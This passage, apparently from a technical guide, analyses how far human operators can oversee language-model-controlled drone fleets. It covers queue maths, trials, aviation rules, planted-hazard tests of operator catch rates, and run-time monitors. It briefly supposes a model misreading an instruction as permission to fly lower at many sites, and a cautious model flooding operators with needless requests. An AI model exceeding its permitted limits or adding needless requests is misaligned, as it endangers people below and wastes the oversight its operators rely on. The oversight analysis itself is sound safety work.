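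Fifteen drones is a reasonable starting estimate for this example because two calculations agree on it. In the simple queue, 15 drones wait an average of 20 seconds, and Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a fan-out of about 15 for a 20-second wait.

Near the limit, slightly slower answers make drones wait much longer. If each answer took 25 seconds instead of 20, the average wait with twenty drones in the simple queue would rise from 40 seconds to 125. Designers should therefore measure operators' answer times with the full fleet, because times measured with one drone will be too short.

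Saephan and Sadler based their own calculation on simulated air taxis. They took the length of radio calls from an experiment in which 12 pilots managed four or twelve aircraft, then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each fleet size. Each aircraft needed about 17 calls an hour. As the fleet grew from four aircraft to twelve, the share of time the pilot spent on calls rose from 28% to 80%, and the average wait rose from 6 seconds to 56. These waits are probably too short, because the simulation allowed no time for switching between aircraft.

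The calls became slightly shorter with more aircraft, falling from about 14.6 seconds to 13.6. Shorter radio calls may just be more efficient, but an operator who approves commands faster may be checking less. Pilots also made mistakes, such as using the wrong call sign, with both four aircraft and twelve. In the same way, an operator could look at one site's car park and approve a flight over another's, so each request should keep the site name, map, picture and buttons together in one panel.

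Earlier research suggests that people perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In the warehouse example, an operator who only answers requests stays within that range with 12 to 21 drones. Saephan and Sadler doubt that the range applies to every kind of multi-aircraft work. If the operator also spends 30% of the time watching flights and talking to site staff, the 70% limit leaves 40% for answering requests, which is enough for 12 drones.

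### What the queue does to each request

A picture taken when a request joins the queue will often be useless by the time the operator sees it, because someone can walk 56 m in 40 seconds. The server should take the picture and start the countdown when the request reaches the operator's screen. By then the drone must already be at a safe waiting point, with enough battery to last through both the queue and the operator's decision.

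Some requests can wait longer than others. Of the three in the short warehouse survey, the requests to approve the plan and the launch come while the drone is on the ground, where a delay uses almost no battery. Only the request to start on the car park comes while it is in the air. If the server puts airborne requests first, their average wait with twenty drones falls from 40 seconds to 17, while the average wait on the ground rises to 51. The only drawback is that some drones take off later.

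Switching between sites also takes mental effort. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a US Air Force report, describes an experiment that tested a display for switching between the cameras of two distant drones. The view rose from the first drone to a height from which both were easier to locate, then descended to the second over several seconds. Despite the delay, people then made better decisions about where to point the second camera. A similar transition could help an operator understand an unfamiliar car park, but it is more suitable for a small fleet, because five extra seconds per answer would triple the wait in a fleet of twenty.

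### When the whole fleet asks at once

The queue formula assumes that drones send requests independently of one another. In real fleets, requests are often linked, because a change in the wind, a temporary flight restriction or a failed mobile mast can affect every drone in a region within seconds.

If the wind rises and the model proposes new routes for ten drones at once, and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last drone waits three minutes. The average wait is 90 seconds, nine times the figure in the table. With twenty drones, the last one waits more than six minutes. In the simple queue with ten drones, a new request has nine others ahead of it about once in 20,000 times, but every gust can produce a queue that long.

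Calls can bunch together even when the pilot's average workload is low. In some of Saephan and Sadler's simulated sessions, the pilot was less busy overall but more calls came close together, so the queues were longer than in sessions with an average workload. A company that launches all its drones at eight o'clock will have the same problem, because they will reach their car parks at about the same time. Staggering the launches by a few minutes would prevent much of the bunching.

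In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (2022), NASA researchers Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues closed areas of airspace without warning, so that pilots had to reroute several delivery drones at once. Pilots who had automated help responded faster and reported much less workload, but nearly all pilots kept the drones out of the closed areas with or without it.

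During a burst, the server can combine requests that depend on the same fact. If ten drones need to change height because of the wind, an operator could approve one new height for all of them, which would take 20 or 30 seconds instead of 200. The server shouldn't combine ten car park crossings, because each crossing depends on who is walking at that site. Landing, holding position and returning need no approval, so a drone low on battery can land or return without waiting behind the others.

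Language models add another source of bursts of requests. If the same model flies every drone, a mistake at one site may appear at all of them. For example, the model might misread a new instruction as permission to fly lower and then propose low passes at ten sites. An operator who has approved the first may take the other nine as normal. The server can pause the model across the fleet when it receives a run of similar, unusual requests.

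### Experiments with several aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control when 12 people each supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two. This is encouraging for approval steps in small fleets, but four aircraft are too few to show what happens once requests form a long queue.

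More automation doesn't always save the operator time. In another of the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people supervised one or three aircraft and took longer on a routing task when the automation did more of it. The software was sometimes wrong, so they spent the extra time checking its routes. This checking is good in an approval step, but it means a designer can't assume people will answer faster as the model takes on more work.

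Ruff and Calhoun also report that people did better when two consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Mixing the levels seems to have made them lose track of what the software would do by itself. A company should therefore be careful about using approval at some sites and veto windows at others. An operator who confuses the two might leave a request unanswered, thinking the drone will stay put.

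The largest fleets were in field trials for OFFSET, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two commanders in a mock town in Kentucky in November 2021. In the main sessions, one commander at a time used a virtual-reality headset to direct 81 to 93 real aircraft and ground vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. Only 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates exceeded the overload threshold.

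The commanders could do this because they approved very little. They chose a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and software picked suitable vehicles and planned their routes. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments. Missions ran in phases, and a phase could wait until the commander gave a signal. This is close to plan approval, with one decision covering dozens of vehicles. Aircraft returned on their own when they finished, and others could replace those with low batteries.

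OFFSET does not show that one person can safely approve flights for a hundred drones over a public car park. Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and had helped develop the system. Other team members watched for hazards in the field, changed batteries and prepared the vehicles. The workload figures are partly estimates, because the headset had no eye tracker and the researchers took visual workload from a model. Most importantly, a commander with a comfortable workload may still approve a bad command.

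Research on delivery drones suggests that fleet size matters less than the work each aircraft creates. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) modelled a pilot supervising a large fleet over a city and found that the number of aircraft had only a small effect on workload compared with other visual and mental demands. At a 2025 meeting of a NASA working group, researchers reported that communication was the main driver of workload, according to Commercial UAV News. This fits the queue calculation, where the number of drones matters only because it multiplies the number of requests. A hundred drones that each send one request every ten hours produce 10 requests an hour, fewer than the 12 produced by two drones that each send one every ten minutes.

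One person can oversee far fewer aircraft when flying them requires regular conversations with air traffic control. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft and spoke to controllers using existing procedures.

There is little evidence from fleets flown by language models. Safety pilots stood by during the three-drone flights by Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, so the flights don't show that one person could have supervised all three alone. If an agent declines a command, as theirs did, the exchange could occupy the operator for minutes while other drones wait. Needless questions also take up the operator's time. If a cautious model doubled the number of requests from six an hour to twelve, the fan-out in the warehouse example would fall from 30 to 15.

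### When several operators share a fleet

A company with two operators can give each of them half the drones, or let whoever is free answer the next request from any drone. NASA calls this second arrangement m:N, meaning that *m* people manage *N* aircraft together. For two people, if answers fill a share *ρ* of each person's time, the average wait is

*W* = *sρ*²/(1 − *ρ*²).

The next table compares the two arrangements. Its last column assumes that sharing adds five seconds to each answer, because the person who replies may never have seen the site.

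| Drones for two operators | Each has half the fleet | Both share the fleet | Shared, with 25 s per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 s | 2.5 s | 5 s |
| 40 | 40 s | 16 s | 57 s |

Sharing requests between two operators works very well for the smaller fleet, and it lets one operator take a break without leaving ten drones unanswered. With forty drones, the benefit disappears if operators need five extra seconds to handle a request from an unfamiliar site. A sensible compromise is to give each operator their own sites and send a request to the other operator only after a short wait.

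The formula assumes that a free operator always takes the next request, but people may be less predictable. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* examines how workload, trust and self-confidence affect the way operators divide work, using a simulated delivery task with ten people who had drone expertise. If two operators can both see a difficult request, each might leave it for the other, so the server should assign every request to a named person.

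### What the rules allow

In the United States, the Part 107 rules for small commercial drones prohibit one person from operating several aircraft at the same time. ASSURE (2021), the research alliance that works for the FAA, studied operations with one pilot and several drones to help the agency decide how to change the rule. Operators can already ask the FAA for waivers, which drone light show companies use. In these shows, hundreds of drones follow a stored choreography. The crew check it beforehand and can stop the show, but nobody approves each movement.

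Delivery companies can fly under Part 135, the FAA's rules for air carriers. Saephan and Sadler report that by November 2024, five US operators were certified to make deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, with a group of people sharing responsibility for a larger number of drones. Their certification covers only limited areas. NASA also lists early operations of this kind by Zipline in Ghana and Wing in Australia.

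Operations like these depend on people handling only the exceptions. Suppose one person oversees twenty delivery drones, each flight takes ten minutes, and the person must approve every launch and every parcel release. That makes 240 requests an hour. At 20 seconds each, answering them would take 80 minutes, not counting time spent on faults. If the drones instead fly routes the company has already checked, and one flight in a hundred needs a decision, the same fleet produces about one request an hour.

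The second arrangement depends on how good the automatic safeguards and earlier checks are. At Tolleson, nothing in Amazon's system flagged the new crane for a person to judge. A regulator's approval of a large fleet is therefore evidence about the aircraft, routes and procedures together. It doesn't show that a person could supervise the same number of drones if a language model chose each move.

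The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. They would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying up to 400 feet (about 120 m) above the ground, under an FAA permit or certificate, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The proposal replaces the conventional pilot with flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft in flight, and an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation. A flight coordinator could answer approval requests, though the role is mainly oversight.

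The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for publishing it. Ryan also reports that government auditors had found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. A company should check the final text before designing a job around the proposed roles.

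In the European Union, an operator whose flights are too risky for the basic "open" category generally needs an authorisation from a national authority, based on an assessment of the specific operation. The operator has to justify the number of drones per person as part of its case. A queue calculation using measured answer times would be useful evidence, especially if it includes a burst of approval requests.

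### How many requests a large fleet can afford

Even an operator with enough time may see too many requests to judge them well. Ten drones that each send six requests an hour produce 60 an hour. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. An operator could reach 50 prompts within the first hour while still having two-thirds of their time free.

The table gives two possible budgets. The first allows 60 requests per operator per hour, which keeps the average wait at 10 seconds in the simple queue. The second allows 10 an hour, which was the suggested starting point for one drone's flight but here applies to one operator across the whole fleet.

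| Drones per operator | Each drone may ask, at 60 requests an hour | Each drone may ask, at 10 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every 2 minutes | Every 12 minutes |
| 5 | Every 5 minutes | Every 30 minutes |
| 10 | Every 10 minutes | Every hour |
| 20 | Every 20 minutes | Every 2 hours |
| 100 | Every 100 minutes | Every 10 hours |

The short warehouse survey, with a request every ten minutes, would allow one drone per operator under the stricter budget and ten under the looser one. A designer who wants a larger fleet has to reduce the requests per drone, and can do so safely only by removing the hazard that causes them, for example by photographing the car parks before the sites open or routing the drones around them. Raising a trigger's threshold would also reduce requests, but some of the requests it dropped might have been for dangerous commands.

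The company could also divide the approval requests among several people. If each drone needed one approval before starting on its car park, the remote operator for twenty warehouses would get 40 requests an hour about sites they can see only through a camera. A member of staff at each warehouse would get two an hour, and could look at the staff entrance before answering. The remote operator would then deal with lost links, changes of plan and requests that nobody on site had answered.

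## Estimating and testing how much protection approval gives

A member of staff who can see the car park should judge approval requests better than a remote operator responsible for twenty sites. The company still needs to know how much better, and whether approval by either person prevents enough harm to justify the delay. It can estimate this roughly before any flights, but it then has to test the estimate, because most of the evidence about human approval comes from coders, pilots and students.

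### Four chances multiplied together

An approval step stops a dangerous command only if a trigger sends a request, the operator can see or know about the hazard, the operator notices it and refuses, and the refusal comes before the harm. The protection is the product of these four chances, each taken from the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a designer assumes 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The protection is then

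0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.16.

The approval step would stop about 16 of every 100 dangerous commands that get past the flight limits. The rest would cause harm unless luck or the automatic stop prevented it.

The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so this design can't stop more than 40%. Raising the chance of a refusal from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the protection to 0.32, while perfect triggers would raise it only to 0.18.

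The catch rate in this example is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. A test in which every hazard is visible would give 40%. Both figures exclude commands that never triggered an approval request.

A command doesn't run until someone approves it, so the last factor is below 1 only because some dangers reach the drone while it waits. The factor would be lower with a veto window, where a command runs unless someone stops it in time. A few dangerous commands never run because their requests expire, but these shouldn't count as catches, since harmless requests expire too.

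### Four hazards at the warehouse

The next table applies the same calculation to an operator standing on the site. All the values are assumptions, chosen to show where each safeguard is weakest.

| Hazard | Request appears | Operator can see or know | Operator notices and refuses | Refusal is in time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car park | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
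| New crane beside the route | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Neighbour's windows | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Low helicopter | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The operator's attention is the weakest factor in protecting people in the car park. If operators had to name what is below the drone before seeing the command, and this raised the chance of a refusal from 0.5 to 0.7, protection would rise from 0.36 to 0.50. A remote operator who sees only coordinates might have a 0.05 chance of knowing about the people, which gives a protection of about 0.02 however carefully they read.

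The operator can see the crane but has to realize that it affects one of the forty flight legs. Asking the site manager about cranes before each job and drawing a no-fly zone around them would help more, because the zone doesn't depend on the operator's attention.

Requests about the neighbour's windows are rare, because the zone and altitude triggers depend on the drone's position. Even if the model can't point the camera at the windows, it can fly the drone to a place where they come into view. The server could calculate the camera's view from the camera angle and the drone's position, and refuse any view that includes the windows.

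An ordinary survey command doesn't show whether a helicopter is nearby, so an approval request would be open when one is nearby only by chance. Refusing the command also leaves the drone hovering in the helicopter's way. Even if a receiver detected every helicopter and triggered a request each time, protection would reach only 0.17. The automatic descent described earlier, or the operator's button for it, addresses the danger directly.

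The four results average 0.18. A company that reported only this average would hide the fact that approval does almost nothing about helicopters.

### What approval costs

Waiting for approval makes each survey longer. If 39 requests made in the air add about five minutes to a 25-minute flight, the drone flies a fifth longer to take the same pictures. A motor or battery then has a fifth more time in which to fail, though the risk is small if the drone waits above empty ground.

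Operators also refuse harmless commands. Suppose 10 of 1,000 held commands are dangerous, and the operator refuses 20% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the harmless ones. The operator then blocks 2 dangerous commands and about 30 harmless ones. If each needless refusal wastes five minutes of work, about 75 minutes are lost for each dangerous command blocked. That is a small loss if the command could have injured someone, but a large one if it would only have spoiled a photograph.

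False reassurance can be worse than either drawback, because a designer who believes that a person checks everything dangerous may widen the fence or make a trigger less sensitive. Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that developers rarely ask whether reliable oversight is even possible in a given system.

Suppose 40 dangerous commands a year get past the flight limits. An approval step with a protection of 0.16 reduces them to about 34. If the company then relaxes the limits and 50 get past, 42 remain after approval, which is more than the company had with the old limits and no approval step. With protection *P*, approval makes up for a rise in dangerous commands of at most

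*P*/(1 − *P*),

which is 19% here. Designers should therefore set the flight limits as if the operator will approve every request.

### Planting hazards in ordinary sessions

Real dangerous commands are too rare to measure a catch rate, so the company has to plant simulated ones. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A test for drones could work as follows:

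1. Write a set of dangerous commands for each hazard, with a harmless twin for each one, such as the same crossing over an empty car park.
2. Run all of them through the tool server without an operator, and count how many trigger a request.
3. Choose positions in the session at random, so that some planted requests come at the start of a shift and others after several hours.
4. Show them to operators among ordinary requests. Approving one must not release any command.
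5. Record each answer, the time it took and what the screen showed. Count expired requests separately.
6. Tell the operator about the planted hazard as soon as they have answered.

The second step, measuring the triggers, takes no operator time, so the company can try thousands of commands. To separate the other factors, the company should plant some hazards that appear in the picture and others that an operator could discover only by looking up or asking someone.

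Planting all the hazards early in a session gives little evidence of how well people review the fortieth request. If hazards are planted only in long sessions, the result may depend on which people work those sessions.

A planted hazard can itself be dangerous during a real flight, because an operator who suddenly sees a crowd under the drone might cut the motors. It is safest to start in a simulator, with operators working a full-length shift. In real flights, the drone should be holding position above empty ground when the planted request appears.

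Operators should know that the company plants hazards, but not when. This will probably make them look more carefully, which is useful if the company keeps planting hazards in service. If it stops, the measured catch rate won't apply. Knowing about a test also doesn't guarantee that people will be vigilant. Anthropic's coding testers knew someone was evaluating them, and still caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

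Planted hazards should be rare, because operators who see one in every five requests will expect the next. If one request in fifty contains a planted hazard, testing 30 hazards requires 1,500 requests. At three requests per flight, that takes 500 warehouse survey flights. A design with fewer requests per flight takes longer to test, which is another reason to use a simulator.

A high catch rate means little unless the operator's refusal rate for safe commands is also known, because an operator who refuses everything catches every hazard. An operator who refuses 80% of the dangerous commands and 5% of the matching harmless ones is judging the scene, but if the second figure is 60%, the operator is mostly refusing by habit.

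The company should then run the same commands in a simulator with no approval step, to see how many accidents the flight limits and the automatic stop prevent without a person. It should also give the same commands, maps and pictures to an automated reviewer, and count how many of the reviewer's misses the operator catches. Suppose the reviewer blocks 25 of 30 dangerous commands and the operator catches 24. If the operator catches 4 of the reviewer's 5 misses, the two together stop 29. If the operator catches none of those 5, the approval step adds delay but stops no dangerous commands beyond those the reviewer blocks, even though the operator caught 80% of them.

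### How many planted hazards are enough

A catch rate of 24 out of 30 looks like a solid 80%, but chance could easily have produced it from a true rate of 70% or 88%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted hazards and *z* is 1.96.

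| Planted hazards | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

Thirty planted hazards are enough to tell a good approval step from one that performs like the coding testers, but too few to choose between two decent designs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60%, a company would need about 97 for each design.

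The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but one person's answers tend to be similar. Suppose three operators each face ten hazards, and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2. The 30 answers then carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 50% to 94%. Testing thirty operators on one hazard each is therefore much better than testing three operators on ten each.

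Showing that misses are rare takes more planted hazards. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of operators catching all *n* hazards would be 0.95ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so operators must catch all 59 hazards before a company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%. If they miss one, the company needs 93 hazards in total. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, it needs 299 hazards with no misses.

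The fence in DroneServer passed this mark when it refused out-of-fence commands in all 62 trials in which a model sent one. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trials repeated one mission with a destination 50 km away. A better reason to trust the fence is that it uses a simple calculation, which gives the same answer every time. Even so, Ramos Silva and Burke found during testing that a fault in their ceiling check could have hidden a breach of the fence. They also list what they haven't verified, such as how the fence behaves for all possible inputs. A tired operator isn't as consistent as a calculation, so the evidence for how well people catch bad commands comes mostly from counting their decisions in trials.

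### Warning signs in service logs

Planted hazards give occasional measurements. Between them, the logs can show that operators may have stopped checking.

| Sign in the log | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers come faster than anyone could read the request | The operator isn't looking | The operator was already watching the car park |
| Answers get faster during a shift | Fatigue | Practice |
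| The operator approves before the picture has loaded | The picture plays no part in the decision | The operator can see the site directly |
| The operator refuses crowded and empty scenes equally often | Refusal by habit | Too few crowded scenes to compare |
| The operator approves although the detector has marked a person | Automation bias or haste | The detector mistook a post for a person |
| The operator stops the drone seconds after approving | The operator looked too late | Someone walked in after the approval |
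| The automatic stop operates during an approved crossing | The operator approved a dangerous command | Someone walked in after the approval |

The planted-hazard test can set the threshold for a suspiciously fast answer. If every operator who caught a hazard took at least three seconds, faster answers are worth checking. The earlier model of attentive remote pilots gives a rough check on the threshold. Under that model, only about 3% of answers would come within one second, but those pilots were entering manoeuvres, which takes longer than pressing a button.

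A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an operator is careless. Suppose 1% of held commands are dangerous, and an excellent operator refuses 80% of those and no others. That operator would still have a 9% chance of approving 300 requests in a row. The last two signs in the table are more informative because each points to a particular flight that somebody can investigate.

The company should use these signs to change the design or the shift, not to discipline people. If it penalises fast answers, operators can wait three seconds before pressing the button. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise their own fatigue and rotating them between tasks. A company could start a rotation when answers begin to speed up, then plant a few hazards to check whether the rotation has helped.

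The logs can't replace the test, because if the operator approves a dangerous crossing and nobody is hurt, the record may look exactly like the record of a safe crossing.

### Credit for a human check in the SORA risk assessment

A company that needs permission for riskier drone flights in the European Union usually prepares a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the current method. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

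The drone's size, its top speed and the population density of the area it flies over determine a ground risk class, which safeguards can lower. Air risk has its own classes. The ground and air classes together give a level from I to VI, which determines how much the operator has to prove.

A crew that watches the ground for people can lower the ground risk class by one. According to EASA, a drop of one class means, in most cases, that risk falls by about 90%. At the warehouse, the assumed protection for people in the car park was 36%. To reach 90% with four equal factors, each would have to be about 0.97.

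EASA gives this credit only at the lowest level of robustness, where the operator normally declares that the safeguard is good enough and the authority may ask for evidence. A more rigorous demonstration does not increase the credit. The credit is therefore not evidence that a watching crew prevents 90% of deaths. The credit applies to observing the ground, and EASA's list of ground safeguards has no separate entry for approving commands. An authority may accept safeguards that are not on the list, and a planted-hazard test would be good evidence for command approval.

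Lowering the ground risk class by one can make a large practical difference. If the quadcopter is under 1 m across, has a top speed below 25 m/s and flies over an area with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, its ground risk class is 5. If its air risk is in class b, the second lowest, the operation is at level IV, where EASA has to issue a report verifying the design. Using ground observers lowers the ground risk class to 4 and the operation to level III, where the national authority may accept a statement from the drone's designer.

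This assessment largely leaves out the moment when the shift ends. For flights up to 152 m, EASA suggests population maps with 200 by 200 m squares. Forty people in one square are a density of 1,000 per square kilometre, which is well inside the same band, even if all forty are under the drone. EASA also warns that maps based on census data typically show industrial areas as unpopulated, even when many people are there for part of the day.

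Keeping the drone within the pilot's sight can usually lower the air risk class by one. So can observers who scan the sky, provided their warnings reach the pilot in less than 15 seconds. People therefore receive explicit credit for reducing the risk from other aircraft, the hazard against which command approval did worst in the warehouse estimate. They receive it because an observer can look for a helicopter at any time, and the pilot can respond by descending.

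EASA excludes privacy from SORA, so refusing to film the neighbour's windows earns no credit. National authorities may still consider it.

In the UK Civil Aviation Authority's version of the assessment, *OSO 19* covers design features that detect human errors or help people recover from them, such as "acknowledgment features". That description fits a prompt that asks a crew member to confirm their own action, but when an operator approves a model's command, a person is checking for the machine's errors.

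The CAA's *OSO 20* is more useful for testing. At medium robustness, the applicant must use demonstrations or simulations to evaluate whether the operator's screen and controls suit the mission. A simulator session with planted hazards could form part of that evaluation, but it is unclear whether authorities would require anything so thorough. DroneLife (2026) describes the human-factors requirements in the European method as a challenge to enforce.

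### Credit for a language model

The rules for AI in aviation are still drafts. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not responded to the comments by September 2026. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

EASA has also drafted non-binding guidance for more automated systems, the third issue of its AI concept paper, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Ramos Silva and Burke report that the draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the user can't control how the developer built it. Such a model may be used only up to development assurance level D, the lowest that carries any requirements, and must not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. A drone company therefore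 could not base a safety claim on the model's good judgement, even if the model did very well on safety tests.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", though the draft might seem to leave the operator as the safeguard. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A catch rate measured late in a shift would be much better evidence of that than a diagram showing a person in the loop.

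The same paper divides AI systems into levels according to the human role. If an operator approved every command, the system would probably be at level 1, where AI assists a person's decision. If the system made routine moves by itself under the operator's supervision, it would be at level 2. Level 3 covers operations with little or no human intervention in real time. Ramos Silva and Burke think DroneServer would most likely belong at level 3, in a category that EASA illustrates with one operator supervising a fleet of drones.

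According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, a person overseeing a level 3 system may intervene only when the system alerts them. This oversight would depend heavily on what triggers an alert, since an operator who waits for one can't catch a hazard that doesn't trigger it.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets developers use a component that nobody can fully verify. A simple monitor watches the complex component and takes over when it is about to exceed a safe limit. The standard for aircraft is ASTM F3269. Ramos Silva and Burke explain that a formal safety assessment determines how rigorously the developer must build the monitor, and that the monitor must hand control to a recovery function, such as a safe landing.

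DroneServer follows part of this pattern. The language model is the complex component, and the fence and the other limits are the monitor. But nobody has developed that monitor to the required level of assurance, and it mostly refuses commands instead of starting a recovery.

A human approver is too slow and too variable to be the monitor. At the warehouse, the monitor would be the fence, the onboard detector and the automatic stop, and the recovery function would be a landing on the fenced strip. The company would have to show that these keep people safe even when the operator approves a bad crossing.
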